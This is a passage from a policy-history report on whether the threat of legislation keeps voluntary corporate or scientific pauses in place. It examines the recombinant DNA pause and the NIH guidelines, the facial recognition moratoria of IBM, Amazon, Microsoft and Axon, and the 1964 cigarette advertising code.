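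There are other reasons to be cautious. Participants considered hypothetical programmes, and their answers had no consequences for them. In real disputes, campaigners would tell the same people that the programme was a sham, which might undo some of its effect. A fall in support also doesn't necessarily stop a bill, because legislators listen to donors, courts and each other as well. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* describes these experiments as a notable exception in a literature that has mostly ignored how voluntary schemes affect voters, so there is little other work to check them against.

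*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* points out that the public may still benefit when companies' promises displace a law, but only if the companies keep them. Weak compliance is therefore more serious in these cases, because if a promise fails, there may be neither voluntary restraint nor a rule to replace it.

### From pollution to pauses

The evidence that threats encourage companies to promise restraint is reasonably good. The comparison of American states and the European cases support this conclusion despite their different weaknesses, and the experiments show that a company can gain by responding to a threat. There is much less evidence that a continuing threat makes companies keep their promises. Héritier and Eckert come closest to following promises after the threat has weakened, but because they studied only two sectors, they could not compare these promises with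 similar ones still under a strong threat. Short and Toffel's work suggests that a threat made at the outset predicts compliance poorly and that continuing inspection predicts it better. A continuing threat of legislation may still play a role, but none of these researchers measured its effect separately.

Nearly all of this work concerns pollution, and a pause differs from a pollution cut in ways that could make it easier or harder to sustain. A factory can reduce its emissions by a few per cent a year and may save money by wasting less, as chemical firms did when they made production more efficient, whereas a company that stops selling a product loses the revenue at once. The closest example to a pause in this literature comes from Juul, a maker of nicotine vaping devices, which restricted shop sales of its sweet and fruity flavours. Malhotra interprets this as an attempt to prevent a ban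 on all flavours or on all shop sales, but offers it as an illustration and did not test it.

A pause in sales may be easier to check than compliance with a chemical industry code. King and Lenox needed ten years of data and a weighting scheme to find out whether members of Responsible Care were improving, whereas customers can tell that a pause in sales has ended when they can buy the product again. King and Lenox's findings may therefore be too pessimistic about a few well-known companies that publicly stop selling something. For a pause in research, the findings may be too optimistic, because a laboratory can resume work in private and need not report it.

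## Did bills in Congress keep recombinant DNA research within its rules?

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA at specific points with enzymes and to join pieces from different organisms. They could put this recombinant DNA into a bacterium, usually *Escherichia coli*, which copied the DNA each time it divided.

*E. coli* lives in the human gut, and some biologists worried that an altered strain might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In 1974 they paused certain experiments for about seven months, and afterwards they worked under safety rules. Every bill in Congress came after the pause had ended, so the pause should be considered separately from the years of compliance that followed.

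### The pause of 1974–75

Paul Berg of Stanford University postponed part of an experiment before anyone asked scientists in general to hold back. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how a microbiologist telephoned Berg in June 1971 to object to the planned work. Berg's group wanted to combine bacterial genes with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed the *E. coli* step that autumn.

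Two years later, scientists at a conference on nucleic acids asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 the committee asked scientists worldwide to join its members in deferring two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that their strain did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in a new host. The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop such molecules from spreading. The committee also called for an international meeting early in 1975, so the pause had an approximate review date as well as a condition for ending.

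About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They agreed that most work could go ahead with precautions, but continued the ban on the most worrying experiments. The precautions included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them.

No bill threatened these scientists in 1974. Senator Edward Kennedy held a half-day hearing two months after Asilomar, and the first bill came almost two years after that. The scientists' stated concern at the time was danger to laboratory workers and the public. Berg later recalled a fear that public debate would bring crippling restrictions, so some of them may have anticipated outside control. But he had already shelved his own experiment in 1971, when the only pressure came from other biologists. Conviction and peer pressure explain the pause well enough, and it helped that the pause was short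 and covered only some experiments.

The pause also failed to keep legislators away. Time's *Doomsday*, a 1977 cover story, reported that the scientists left Asilomar thinking they had calmed the public, but found that they had alarmed it. *Pathogen Security* credits scientists with avoiding restrictive legislation by acting early, but in doing so they also alerted legislators that there was something to regulate.

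The Asilomar agreement may not have lasted well. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson writes that by 1976 the voluntary agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". Congress had no bill before it then, so this is some evidence that restraint weakens without the threat of legislation. But Fredrickson was not a neutral witness, because he had become director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, in 1975 and was explaining why NIH had issued its own rules without waiting for an environmental impact statement.

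### Rules that did not cover industry

NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* replaced the Asilomar recommendations in June 1976 and were stricter. They prohibited some experiments and assigned others to one of four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good laboratory practice (P1) to airlocks and sealed cabinets (P4). An institution that received NIH money for recombinant DNA work had to follow the guidelines in all such work, whoever paid for it. NIH could cut off funds for a project that broke the rules or for all recombinant DNA projects at the institution.

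So for most university scientists, a funding condition had replaced the voluntary promise. Private companies that took no NIH money were still free to ignore the guidelines. Three weeks before the guidelines came out, Fredrickson met some 30 industry representatives, who seemed hesitant to commit to following them. Their main concern was that they would have to reveal trade secrets, according to *Impacts of Applied Genetics*, a 1981 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

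Kennedy and Senator Jacob Javits then asked President Ford to extend the guidelines to all research. Ford's administration set up a committee of federal agencies, chaired by Fredrickson, to find out how. In *Summary Statement*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Fredrickson (1977) reported that the committee had found no existing law, or combination of laws, that clearly covered all uses of the technique. The committee wanted a new law requiring projects to register and laboratories to have a licence.

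### The halt in Cambridge

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, acted sooner than Congress. Its council held a hearing on recombinant DNA research at the local universities on 23 June 1976, the day NIH released its guidelines. *A Controversy On Tape* recounts that James Watson, a Nobel laureate, and Paul Berg wrote to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, because they feared he would ban the work altogether. After a second hearing on 7 July, the council called a halt.

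Accounts of the halt differ. *Red Tape and DNA*, a 1978 article by Chira in Harvard's student newspaper, describes a three-month moratorium on all recombinant DNA research, which the council later extended by four months. Time reported that Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) agreed, at the council's request, to stop only work that needed P3 laboratories, the second-highest level of containment. By Time's account the halt was voluntary, though the request came from a council whose mayor wanted to go further.

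A citizens' board spent months questioning experts, and in February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that let the work resume under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. Workers in one Harvard laboratory said the halt had kept them from pursuing a discovery that researchers at the University of California then made, which suggests that the Harvard laboratory had complied. Many Harvard professors bitterly resented the halt and presumably did not keep to it out of conviction. Cambridge is therefore the best evidence in this history that a threatened rule can make people keep a pause, although the threat came from a city council that could act within weeks. It doesn't show what would have happened if the threat had faded, because the halt ended with an ordinance.

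A few other places passed their own rules. Berkeley, California, required private research to follow the NIH guidelines, and Maryland and New York adopted the most comprehensive state laws. Companies in those places were subject to these laws whether or not Congress passed a bill.

### What the bills would have done

Local rules gave scientists a reason to want a federal law. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* (*Chronicle of Higher Education*, August 1977) reports that many researchers had urged Congress that spring to set uniform national standards, because towns were starting to write different ones. They wanted federal rules to override local ones, which is called preemption. They feared that Congress would instead pass a bill that added federal controls and left the local rules in place.

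Senator Kennedy introduced S. 1217 for the Carter administration on 1 April 1977 and then rewrote it. The new version would have created an independent national commission to set safety standards and license laboratories. Six of its 11 members would have come from outside biology. The bill also provided for federal inspectors and fines. A local committee at each institution would have had to approve experiments, and a third of its members would have been non-biologists with no connection to the institution. Kennedy also wanted towns and states to remain free to set stricter rules.

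Scientists organised against the bill. Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology, objected that it would create an unnecessary bureaucracy and give laypeople too much authority. More than two dozen scientific societies agreed on principles for any legislation, and the bill departed from several of them. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reports that 137 delegates to that summer's Gordon Conference, the annual meeting where scientists had first raised the alarm in 1973, signed a letter to Congress opposing the bill.

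Representative Paul Rogers proposed milder legislation. His first bill, H.R. 7897, stalled in 1977, and he and Representative Harley Staggers replaced it in February 1978 with H.R. 11192. *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a memorandum by Zimmerman, a House staff member who worked on the bill, describes it as a two-year interim measure. It would have applied the safety sections of the NIH guidelines to everyone, including companies. The Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare could have inspected laboratories, suspended grants, imposed a civil penalty of $5,000 or asked a court to stop the work. A town could have kept a stricter rule only if it was necessary to protect health or the environment. Fredrickson personally endorsed the bill.

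The penalty was small, so drug companies might not have feared it much. They had more reason to fear inspection and the loss of secrecy. The interim bill would have changed little for universities that already followed the guidelines, except to protect them against local rules. Harvard lobbied hard to strengthen that protection.

Sources give different totals for the bills. Fredrickson counts 12 in the 95th Congress (1977–1978), beginning with one that Senator Dale Bumpers introduced in February 1977. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* gives "no fewer than twelve" for 1976 to 1979, which is probably the same group with looser dates. These and other official accounts identify 11 bills from the 95th Congress by number, along with one House resolution, so 12 is about right. Higher totals include later years. Many of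 the bills overlapped, and only S. 1217 and H.R. 11192 got through full committee.

### Why Congress passed none of them

Neither bill reached the floor of its chamber, according to Johnson's (1982) briefing for members of Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. Zimmerman argues that the 1977 bills failed over administrative detail. Legislators already agreed to use NIH's safety standards, but they offered so many amendments on procedure that the bills lost momentum. Chira found a more basic disagreement over whether federal law should override local rules. Kennedy would not accept strong federal preemption, but Senate aides thought his bill could not pass without some form of it.

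According to OTA, three developments had removed much of the pressure for a law by the end of 1977. NIH had given its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which advised on the guidelines, wider expertise and more responsibilities. Scientists had come to think the research was less dangerous than they had feared. They had also lobbied hard, circulating reports that supported this view as soon as they had them, some still in draft.

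The change to the committee somewhat supports the idea that self-regulation pre-empted a law, though by then a government agency was running the self-regulation. The other two developments make the bills' failure hard to use as a test of their influence, because the belief that the research was safe weakened the case for a law and for strict guidelines at the same time.

### Who kept to the guidelines

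Compliance in universities was good but not perfect, even while the bills were pending. A science writer who spent three months in a university laboratory in 1976 found that among younger researchers "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". In 1977 Charles Thomas, a Harvard researcher, was accused of running experiments that needed more containment than his laboratory had. Harvard Medical School and NIH later reported that he had essentially followed the guidelines but had not obtained NIH's approval for the experiments. The case came to light only because a local citizen complained. A Senate subcommittee concluded in August 1978 that most researchers had been conscientious, but that others had substituted their own judgement for NIH's.

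By early 1981 OTA knew of three violations, none of which had threatened health or the environment. NIH had accepted that the first two were misunderstandings and was still investigating the third. OTA drew no firm conclusion from the small number, because scientists might not have reported others.

The threat of losing NIH funding explains university compliance better than the bills do. That threat existed before Congress had a bill and after the bills had died, and NIH was willing to act on it. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without authorisation. The foreword to Fredrickson's memoir describes the penalties as rather harsh. They affected Cline's existing NIH grants and his ability to win new ones for three years. No bill on recombinant DNA was moving through Congress at the time.

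Companies had no NIH grants to lose, so their behaviour is a better test of the bills' effect. The National Library of Medicine states that federal agencies compelled private laboratories to follow the guidelines, but OTA and Johnson, writing much nearer the time, both describe industry's compliance as voluntary. In December 1978 the Food and Drug Administration announced that it meant to require compliance from companies seeking approval for products made with recombinant DNA. After several respondents questioned its authority, its commissioner and Fredrickson drafted a voluntary procedure instead.

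The revised guidelines of December 1978 invited companies to register their projects with NIH. A section added in January 1980 explained how they could have their work reviewed without exposing trade secrets. Firms such as Genentech and Eli Lilly voluntarily submitted proposals for large-scale production. NIH approved some requests for cultures of up to 750 litres on condition that its observers could inspect the plant. The observers made at least one visit.

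OTA found no evidence that any company had broken the guidelines, but hardly anyone could have found any. From September 1980 a company's own biosafety committee decided whether its plant met the standard, members of NIH's committee could visit only to gather information, and NIH could not penalise a company that failed to comply. Patricia King, a lawyer on NIH's committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because the committee seemed to be approving work it had no power to control.

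Companies' cooperation with the guidelines became more formal after the main bills died in 1978. It should have weakened if the bills had been holding companies to the guidelines. The companies that hesitated in June 1976 faced no bill at the time, which fits the claim that a threat was needed, but firms submitted their production plans after the bills had died. This is partly because few companies were doing this research while the threat was greatest, and most of the work that a law would have regulated came later.

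OTA nevertheless thought the threat of legislation still mattered. It listed the possibility of a statute, which companies had tried to avoid, among their reasons to comply. It also worried that newer firms might take shortcuts because they had not lived through "the period when legislation seemed inevitable". This fits the idea that companies can keep responding to a threat they remember after the bills have stalled. But this was OTA's own judgement, and it quoted no company to support it. In July 1982, four years after the bills had stalled, Johnson reported that most industries were still choosing to comply.

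Companies also had other reasons to follow the guidelines. If someone was injured, a court would probably judge negligence by the guidelines, so ignoring them was risky. Following them was fairly cheap for drug companies, which already took similar precautions to keep their products pure. A firm that planned to sell a drug would also eventually need the Food and Drug Administration's approval. When restraint costs so little, even a remote threat of legislation could be enough to motivate it, but so could any of these other reasons alone.

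### Did the rules loosen because the bills died?

NIH loosened the guidelines in several steps. The revision that took effect in January 1979 exempted some experiments and lowered the required containment for almost all the others. In January 1980 NIH moved most work with *E. coli* K-12, a standard laboratory strain used in about 80% of experiments, to the lowest containment level. From November 1980 about 97% of permitted experiments no longer needed federal registration or review. In July 1981 NIH exempted research with K-12 from the guidelines.

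All of this came after the main bills had stalled, but the order of earlier events suggests that the end of the threat of legislation was not why restraint eased.

| Date | Bills in Congress | Evidence and guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| January 1977 | None yet | NIH's committee starts revising the guidelines |
| February–April 1977 | Bumpers introduces the first bill and Kennedy introduces S. 1217 | The microbiologist Roy Curtiss reports that K-12 experiments pose no danger to people |
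| June–July 1977 | A Senate committee approves S. 1217 | Infection experts meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, find the feared hazards unsubstantiated |
| September–October 1977 | S. 1217 stalls | NIH publishes looser draft guidelines |
| March–June 1978 | Two House committees approve H.R. 11192, but six senators concede that a law is unlikely | NIH and its parent department are still reviewing the draft |
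| January 1979 | The bills have lapsed | The looser guidelines take effect |
| January 1980 | Senator Adlai Stevenson introduces S. 2234 | NIH eases the rules for most K-12 work |

NIH's committee began revising the rules before the first bill existed and published a looser draft while a law still seemed possible. The changes also followed the evidence, since Curtiss's findings were about the strain K-12 and NIH relaxed the rules for K-12 the most. If scientists had only been waiting for Congress to lose interest, they would have had no particular reason to start with that strain.

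In January 1980, NIH loosened its rules even as a new bill appeared in Congress. Stevenson's bill, introduced on the 29th, would have made companies and others outside the guidelines notify the government of their work. NIH published the looser rules for K-12 the same day. The bill was a weak threat, however, since Congress took no action on it.

According to the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, several other industrialised countries seem to have relaxed their oversight at roughly the same time. American bills would not have bound scientists in those countries. The countries did influence each other, as *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* shows in describing how NIH included European recommendations when it revised its rules in December 1978. Even so, a change in scientific opinion across countries explains the similar timing better than the fate of two bills in Washington does.

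Critics at the time doubted that the evidence was good enough to justify looser rules. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, said that NIH was weakening the guidelines "without any scientific criteria whatsoever" and had no programme to measure the risks. NIH did not publish its plan for such a programme until April 1979, after the looser rules had taken effect. Much of the change in opinion came from consulting different experts. Fredrickson admits that the molecular biologists who wrote the first guidelines had lacked advice from specialists in infection, who understood how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. The scientists who now judged the work safe also wanted to proceed with it.

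The bills may still have affected when the rules changed. Fredrickson says the guidelines needed revising within six months but stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. The foreword to his memoir suggests that the revision may have been slow because some members of Congress seemed ready to create a new regulatory agency and because Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, insisted on more public consultation. If so, the threat of legislation helped keep strict rules in place for longer than NIH's scientists thought necessary. King alleged instead that the threat sped up the loosening of the rules. He said Fredrickson had told a meeting that he wanted the looser rules approved before a law took effect. An NIH spokesman denied any such motive and said the proposals were older than the bill then before Congress.

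The remaining rules did not depend on a bill. In April 1981 David Baltimore, who had attended Berg's planning meeting in 1974 and opened the Asilomar conference, and another scientist proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. NIH's committee debated versions of the idea for months. In February 1982 it voted 17 to 3 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding, although no bill on recombinant DNA had got out of a congressional committee since April 1978.

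## What became of the facial recognition pauses when Congress did not act?

Facial recognition software estimates whether faces in different images belong to the same person, so police can use it to identify someone in a photograph or video. In June 2020, IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each promised to withhold some of this software. Amazon and Microsoft tied their promises to a federal law, but Congress had not passed one by December 2026.

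The companies promised the pauses about two weeks after a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, an unarmed Black man, and protests spread across the United States. Studies had already found that the software was less accurate for some races, ages and genders, and civil liberties groups had warned of wrongful arrests. Public anger over the killing also led to a police reform bill in Congress, so the timing alone can't show whether the companies were responding to the bill or to the protests.

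### What each company promised

IBM was the first company to withdraw, on 8 June. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five lawmakers who had recently sponsored police reform legislation, according to Route Fifty's *IBM bows out of facial recognition market* (2020). His letter said that IBM "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" (Axios, *IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, 2020). He also opposed using any such technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. The promise covered every kind of customer and had no end date. But IBM would keep supporting existing clients, as ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality* notes, and Krishna did not explain what made a product "general purpose".

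Amazon followed two days later with a two-paragraph post, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. Rekognition is the company's image analysis service, which includes facial recognition. Organisations that used the software to rescue trafficking victims or find missing children could keep using it. Amazon wrote that Congress "appears ready to take on this challenge" and hoped that a year would be long enough for it to pass suitable rules.

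On 11 June Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in an interview that the company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until there was "a national law in place grounded in human rights". He added that no US police department was then a customer, according to *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police without new* (Los Angeles Times, 2020). Microsoft was therefore promising not to start these sales, which is much easier than stopping them. Smith also promised extra "review factors" for other sales, according to Government Technology, but his main promise did not mention federal agencies or police abroad.

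It isn't clear how much police business Amazon gave up. Courthouse News reported a year later that it was uncertain how widely police used Rekognition. American police could still buy facial recognition from several specialist suppliers, including Clearview AI, NEC and Idemia, which made no similar promise.

### What the bills would have done

House and Senate Democrats introduced their police reform bill, the Justice in Policing Act, on the day of IBM's letter. BloombergQuint's *Amazon to Pause Use of Facial Recognition Software by Police* reports that the bill would have blocked real-time facial recognition on footage from federal officers' body cameras, and Michigan Public (2020) also describes the bill's facial recognition limits as applying to federal law enforcement. Most American police officers work for cities, counties or states, so Amazon's pause covered many forces that these limits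 did not.

The House passed the main bill that month and a new version in March 2021. Talks in the Senate collapsed in September 2021, mainly over how far officers should be personally liable for misconduct. That dispute had little to do with facial recognition or with anything the three companies had done. This makes the case more useful than recombinant DNA, where the bills failed partly because scientists had come to think the research was safe.

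Members of Congress introduced a stricter bill, the Facial Recognition and Biometric Technology Moratorium Act, on 25 June 2020, two weeks after Microsoft's promise. It would have immediately barred federal agencies from using the technology and required state and local police to adopt similar bans to receive money from a major federal grant programme. The ban would have had no time limit, according to Common Dreams' *Congress Introduces Legislation That Effectively Bans Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition* (2020).

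That bill made no progress either. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2021 (Biometric Update, *US federal lawmakers reintroduce biometric surveillance moratorium*) and again in March 2023. The latest attempt was on 25 September 2026, according to *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026). A narrower bill, introduced in February 2026, would ban only the two main immigration enforcement agencies from using facial recognition (Office of Pramila Jayapal, *Markey, Jayapal, Merkley, Wyden Introduce Bill to Ban ICE and CBP Use*, 2026). The moratorium bill is a weak threat because it has returned so often without advancing, though it keeps the subject under discussion.

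These bills would have applied to the agencies that use the software, not the companies that sell it, so a company that broke its promise would not have broken the proposed law. If the law had passed, the company would have lost customers, but so would every rival. Because other suppliers were still selling, three companies' restraint could do little to reassure a legislator who wanted police to stop using the technology altogether.

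### Amazon's year became indefinite

In May 2021, a few weeks before its pause was due to end, Amazon extended it "until further notice" without giving a reason. The Reuters report *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* called the technology a sensitive issue for big companies. Congress had not passed the rules Amazon had hoped for, so the company could have resumed sales and said it had waited as long as it promised.

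The extension is weak evidence that the pause could survive without a threat, because senators were still negotiating over the reform bill. The pause's survival after those talks collapsed is stronger evidence. The terms of service that AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, published in May 2026 still include the moratorium, so on paper the pause has lasted more than four and a half years since the most promising bill failed.

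Amazon's moratorium covers less than its announcement suggested. The announcement referred to "police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology". The current terms rule out only the use of Rekognition's face comparison feature "by police departments in connection with criminal investigations", with an exception for finding missing persons. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of the terms and found that the limit to criminal investigations first appeared on 26 June 2020. A copy from two days earlier did not mention a moratorium.

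Amazon maintains that the pause always had this scope. The new wording appeared the day after legislators introduced the moratorium bill, so a fading threat can't explain it, whether the company narrowed its promise or only clarified it. A simpler explanation is that somebody had to turn a short public statement into contract terms and chose a narrow reading.

The terms also leave some doubt about which agencies the pause covers. AWS sets separate rules for "law enforcement agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations. For example, a trained person must examine the evidence independently before acting on a match, and the agency must tell the public that it uses the system. These rules would have little purpose if the moratorium stopped every such agency from using the feature. AWS defines a law enforcement agency, but the moratorium clause does not define a police department,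 so federal investigators may fall outside the moratorium.

In January 2024, FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool* reported that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition. The Justice Department's description of the project mentioned searching images and videos for nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information". Rekognition can do much of this without comparing faces. Neither Amazon nor the department would tell FedScoop whether the FBI had access to facial recognition. Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the moratorium extended to federal agencies. Amazon did not say, but replied that it was false to suggest it had relaxed the moratorium and that nothing in the disclosure showed a violation.

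Charles Forrest, a former employee, also claimed in a British lawsuit that Amazon had sold Rekognition to UK police. Amazon denies breaking its promise, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition, docs*. Leaked documents also indicate that an Israeli military department uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians for analysis with Rekognition in 2024, according to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition for*. This would not breach the pause, which covers only police, but AWS responded that it could not see what customers were doing with its services. If so, Amazon would also find it hard to notice a police department ignoring the moratorium, and outsiders would find it harder still.

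### Microsoft waited and IBM found a customer

Microsoft later wrote its promise into the terms for its Azure cloud services, which prohibit the use of its facial recognition features by or for police departments in the United States. Like Amazon's wording, the terms do not rule out use by federal agencies. Congress has not passed the national law that Smith asked for, so the condition for ending the pause remains unmet.

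IBM's promise is the hardest to judge. About two months after Krishna's letter, the company signed a £7 million contract with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to work on a police database. Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database* reports that IBM would supply a platform for officers to search for matches using an existing police biometric algorithm. So IBM was helping police run biometric searches without necessarily selling them its own facial recognition.

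A larger contract, worth £54.7 million, followed in 2023. Home Office (2023) published the official award notice for a "Biometrics Matcher Platform", and BidStats' *Biometric Matcher Platform and associated Services* (2023), a copy of a government procurement record, lists IBM as the supplier from June 2023 to June 2028. Liberty Investigates reviewed documents with the news site The Verge, and its article *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* reports that the platform will offer facial recognition to immigration and law enforcement officials.

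Campaigners called this a reversal. Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics and general purpose fear* describes the dispute over whether a system for one government's passports, visas, border controls and police investigations counts as "general purpose". Read literally, the term probably doesn't cover such a system, so IBM may have kept its word. But Krishna had announced the decision in a letter about racial justice and policing, and few readers would have expected IBM to supply a police facial recognition system three years later. TechSpot found that the letter had disappeared from IBM's website in early 2022, apparently without explanation.

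The British contract is weak evidence about whether the threat of an American law mattered, because no bill in Congress would have applied to the Home Office. It does suggest that the company did not keep a broad version of its promise when that would have meant turning down a large sale.

### Cheap restraint and other suppliers

The three promises survived, at least in a narrow form, after the most promising bill had failed, which seems to contradict the claim that restraint depends on a continuing threat of legislation. Microsoft's pause is weak evidence either way, because the company had no American police customers and, like the drug companies that followed the DNA guidelines, gave up so little that it needed hardly any threat to hold back. Amazon's pause is somewhat better evidence because it stopped an existing practice, but nobody outside the company knows how much money was at stake.

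Meanwhile, American law enforcement kept using facial recognition. When legislators reintroduced the moratorium bill in 2023, they cited reports that hundreds of local, state and federal bodies had used the technology, according to the Office of Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal, Markey Lead Colleagues on Legislation to Ban Government Use of Facial* (2023). The FBI has since expanded its biometric and facial recognition capabilities, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows*. Mills notes that the American Civil Liberties Union filed two lawsuits in 2026, one in Maryland and one in Florida, over wrongful arrests that began with false matches. The pauses may have kept three well-known companies out of such cases, but may not have made the cases much rarer.

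### Axon's pause and its return

Axon had more to lose from a pause. It makes the Taser stun gun and is the dominant American supplier of police body cameras, so facial recognition would have been a natural addition to devices that thousands of officers already wore. In June 2019, a year before the other promises, it decided not to put face matching on its cameras.

The decision followed advice from an ethics board that Axon had set up. The board found that the technology was not reliable enough to justify using it on body cameras, and said it should not be deployed until it was far more accurate and worked equally well across races, genders and other groups. The board also said no jurisdiction should adopt it without an open democratic process. Policing Project's *First Report of the Axon AI Ethics Board* records that Axon accepted these recommendations. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith,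 cited "serious ethical concerns" and technical limits in a statement quoted in *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019).

He did not mention a law, but California's legislature was considering Assembly Bill 1215, which would ban facial recognition on police body cameras. The bill became law that October, and the ban expired at the start of 2023. Axon may have thought it pointless to develop a feature that its customers in the most populous state would soon be unable to use. No public evidence shows that it reasoned this way, and the ethics board's advice is enough to explain the decision.

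In December 2025 Axon began a trial with police in Edmonton, Canada. About 50 officers wore cameras that checked faces against a watch list of 6,341 people whom police had flagged as risks and a second list of 724 people with serious outstanding warrants, according to an Associated Press report carried by Sentinel Colorado. The officers did not see the matches, which staff reviewed later at the station. Axon called the trial research and said it was not launching a product. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that a fault stopped the matching for a week, and that Edmonton police were expected to report on the trial before taking further action.

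Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, explained that the technology had become much more accurate, that oversight was clearer and that police still wanted it. On this account, the pause ended because the original reason for it had weakened. But the board had asked for equal performance across races, and Axon told the Associated Press that distance, lighting and angle can still reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people. Barry Friedman, the board's former chair, said that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate or independent testing. He and seven other members had resigned in 2022 over a plan for a drone armed with a Taser, so the people who set the conditions were no longer on the board to decide whether Axon had met them.

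The threat of regulation had also weakened by then. California's ban had expired almost three years earlier, and the Trump administration was trying to discourage states from regulating AI. Axon's return fits the idea that restraint weakens when a law becomes less likely, but the company may also have been waiting for better technology, and it chose to start outside the United States. Its competitor Motorola Solutions faced the same American politics and said it was still holding back from using facial recognition on body cameras to identify people proactively, though it did not rule out doing so later. If the political climate had been the main reason for Axon's return, one might have expected Motorola to move too.

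### Did the companies fear a law or want one?

All three companies that made promises in 2020 said they wanted regulation. Amazon wrote that it had been calling for stronger rules. Malay Mail's *IBM turns away from facial recognition business* (2020) reports that IBM favoured "precision regulation" of the riskiest uses over a complete ban. Microsoft's Smith warned that the country would be no better off if responsible companies left the market to firms "not prepared to take a stand", and said, "We need Congress to act", according to Prothom Alo's *Microsoft won’t sell facial recognition tech to police*. This is the reasoning behind the bridging effect, in which a company is willing to hold back because it expects a law to bind its rivals too.

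All three companies made these statements publicly, when they had reason to look responsible, so the statements aren't conclusive evidence of what the companies wanted. They asked for rules under which companies could sell facial recognition, whereas the moratorium bill would have closed most of the police market. A company could sincerely want such rules and still fear a moratorium, in which case bridging and the deterrent effect would both apply.

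Neither effect explains why the pauses continued after 2021, since both should weaken as a law becomes less likely. A better explanation is that the companies had little to lose by continuing and would have been embarrassed to announce that they were selling to police again.

The wording of the promises may also have helped the pauses last. Amazon's one-year limit meant that it had to decide in 2021 whether to extend its pause or end it, and extending it was bound to attract less criticism. Microsoft has never had to make such a decision, because its promise continues until Congress passes a law "grounded in human rights", and Microsoft can judge for itself whether a law meets that condition.

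A promise to pause until a law passes, like Microsoft's, can also make that law harder to pass. Campaigners who want police to stop using facial recognition altogether have reason to oppose a mild law, because it would allow Microsoft to sell to police. Microsoft would have a reason to lobby for the law only if it wanted police customers. Suppliers that never paused do not need the law, because they can already sell to police.

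An open-ended pause is easiest to promise when a company has little to give up. Microsoft, which had no police customers for facial recognition in the United States, offered to wait for Congress to act, however long that took. Amazon did have police customers, and it first promised to suspend their use of the technology for only a year.

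## Do advertising codes follow the threat of a ban?

Cigarette, food and drug companies depend on advertising, so promising to limit it can cost them much more than Microsoft gave up with its pause. Advertising is also public, so researchers can count the commercials children see and compare them with the companies' promises. Several industries have written advertising codes while officials were preparing rules, and in some cases the threat of regulation then faded or grew while the code remained in force.

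### The cigarette code of 1964

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General, the government's leading spokesman on public health, issued a report on the dangers of smoking. A week later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, proposed three rules. Every cigarette packet and advertisement would have to carry a strong health warning. Advertisements would not be allowed to suggest that smoking was healthy, and companies could make claims about their filters only if they used a measurement that the FTC had approved.

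Pontius (1966), in *Decision and Aftermath*, argues that the manufacturers feared the FTC more than Congress, which was also considering bills. The industry's allies in Congress from tobacco-growing states could hold up a bill, whereas the commission could act quickly. At the FTC's hearings in March, the industry argued that the commission had no power to make such rules and that the matter belonged to Congress. It also said it was working on its own code. Nine manufacturers had adopted the code by early May, and *Time* called it a clear attempt "to forestall, or at least to soften" the FTC's controls.

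The code's timing fits a response to a threat, but the Surgeon General's report had also frightened customers. Pontius cites a magazine estimate that sales fell by 10% to 20% nationwide, so the companies had reason to improve their image even if no rule was coming. The code's content is clearer evidence that they were responding to the FTC. It dealt with health claims and with appeals to young people, for which the commission had suggested a voluntary code. It did not require the health warning, which the companies were fighting hardest to avoid.

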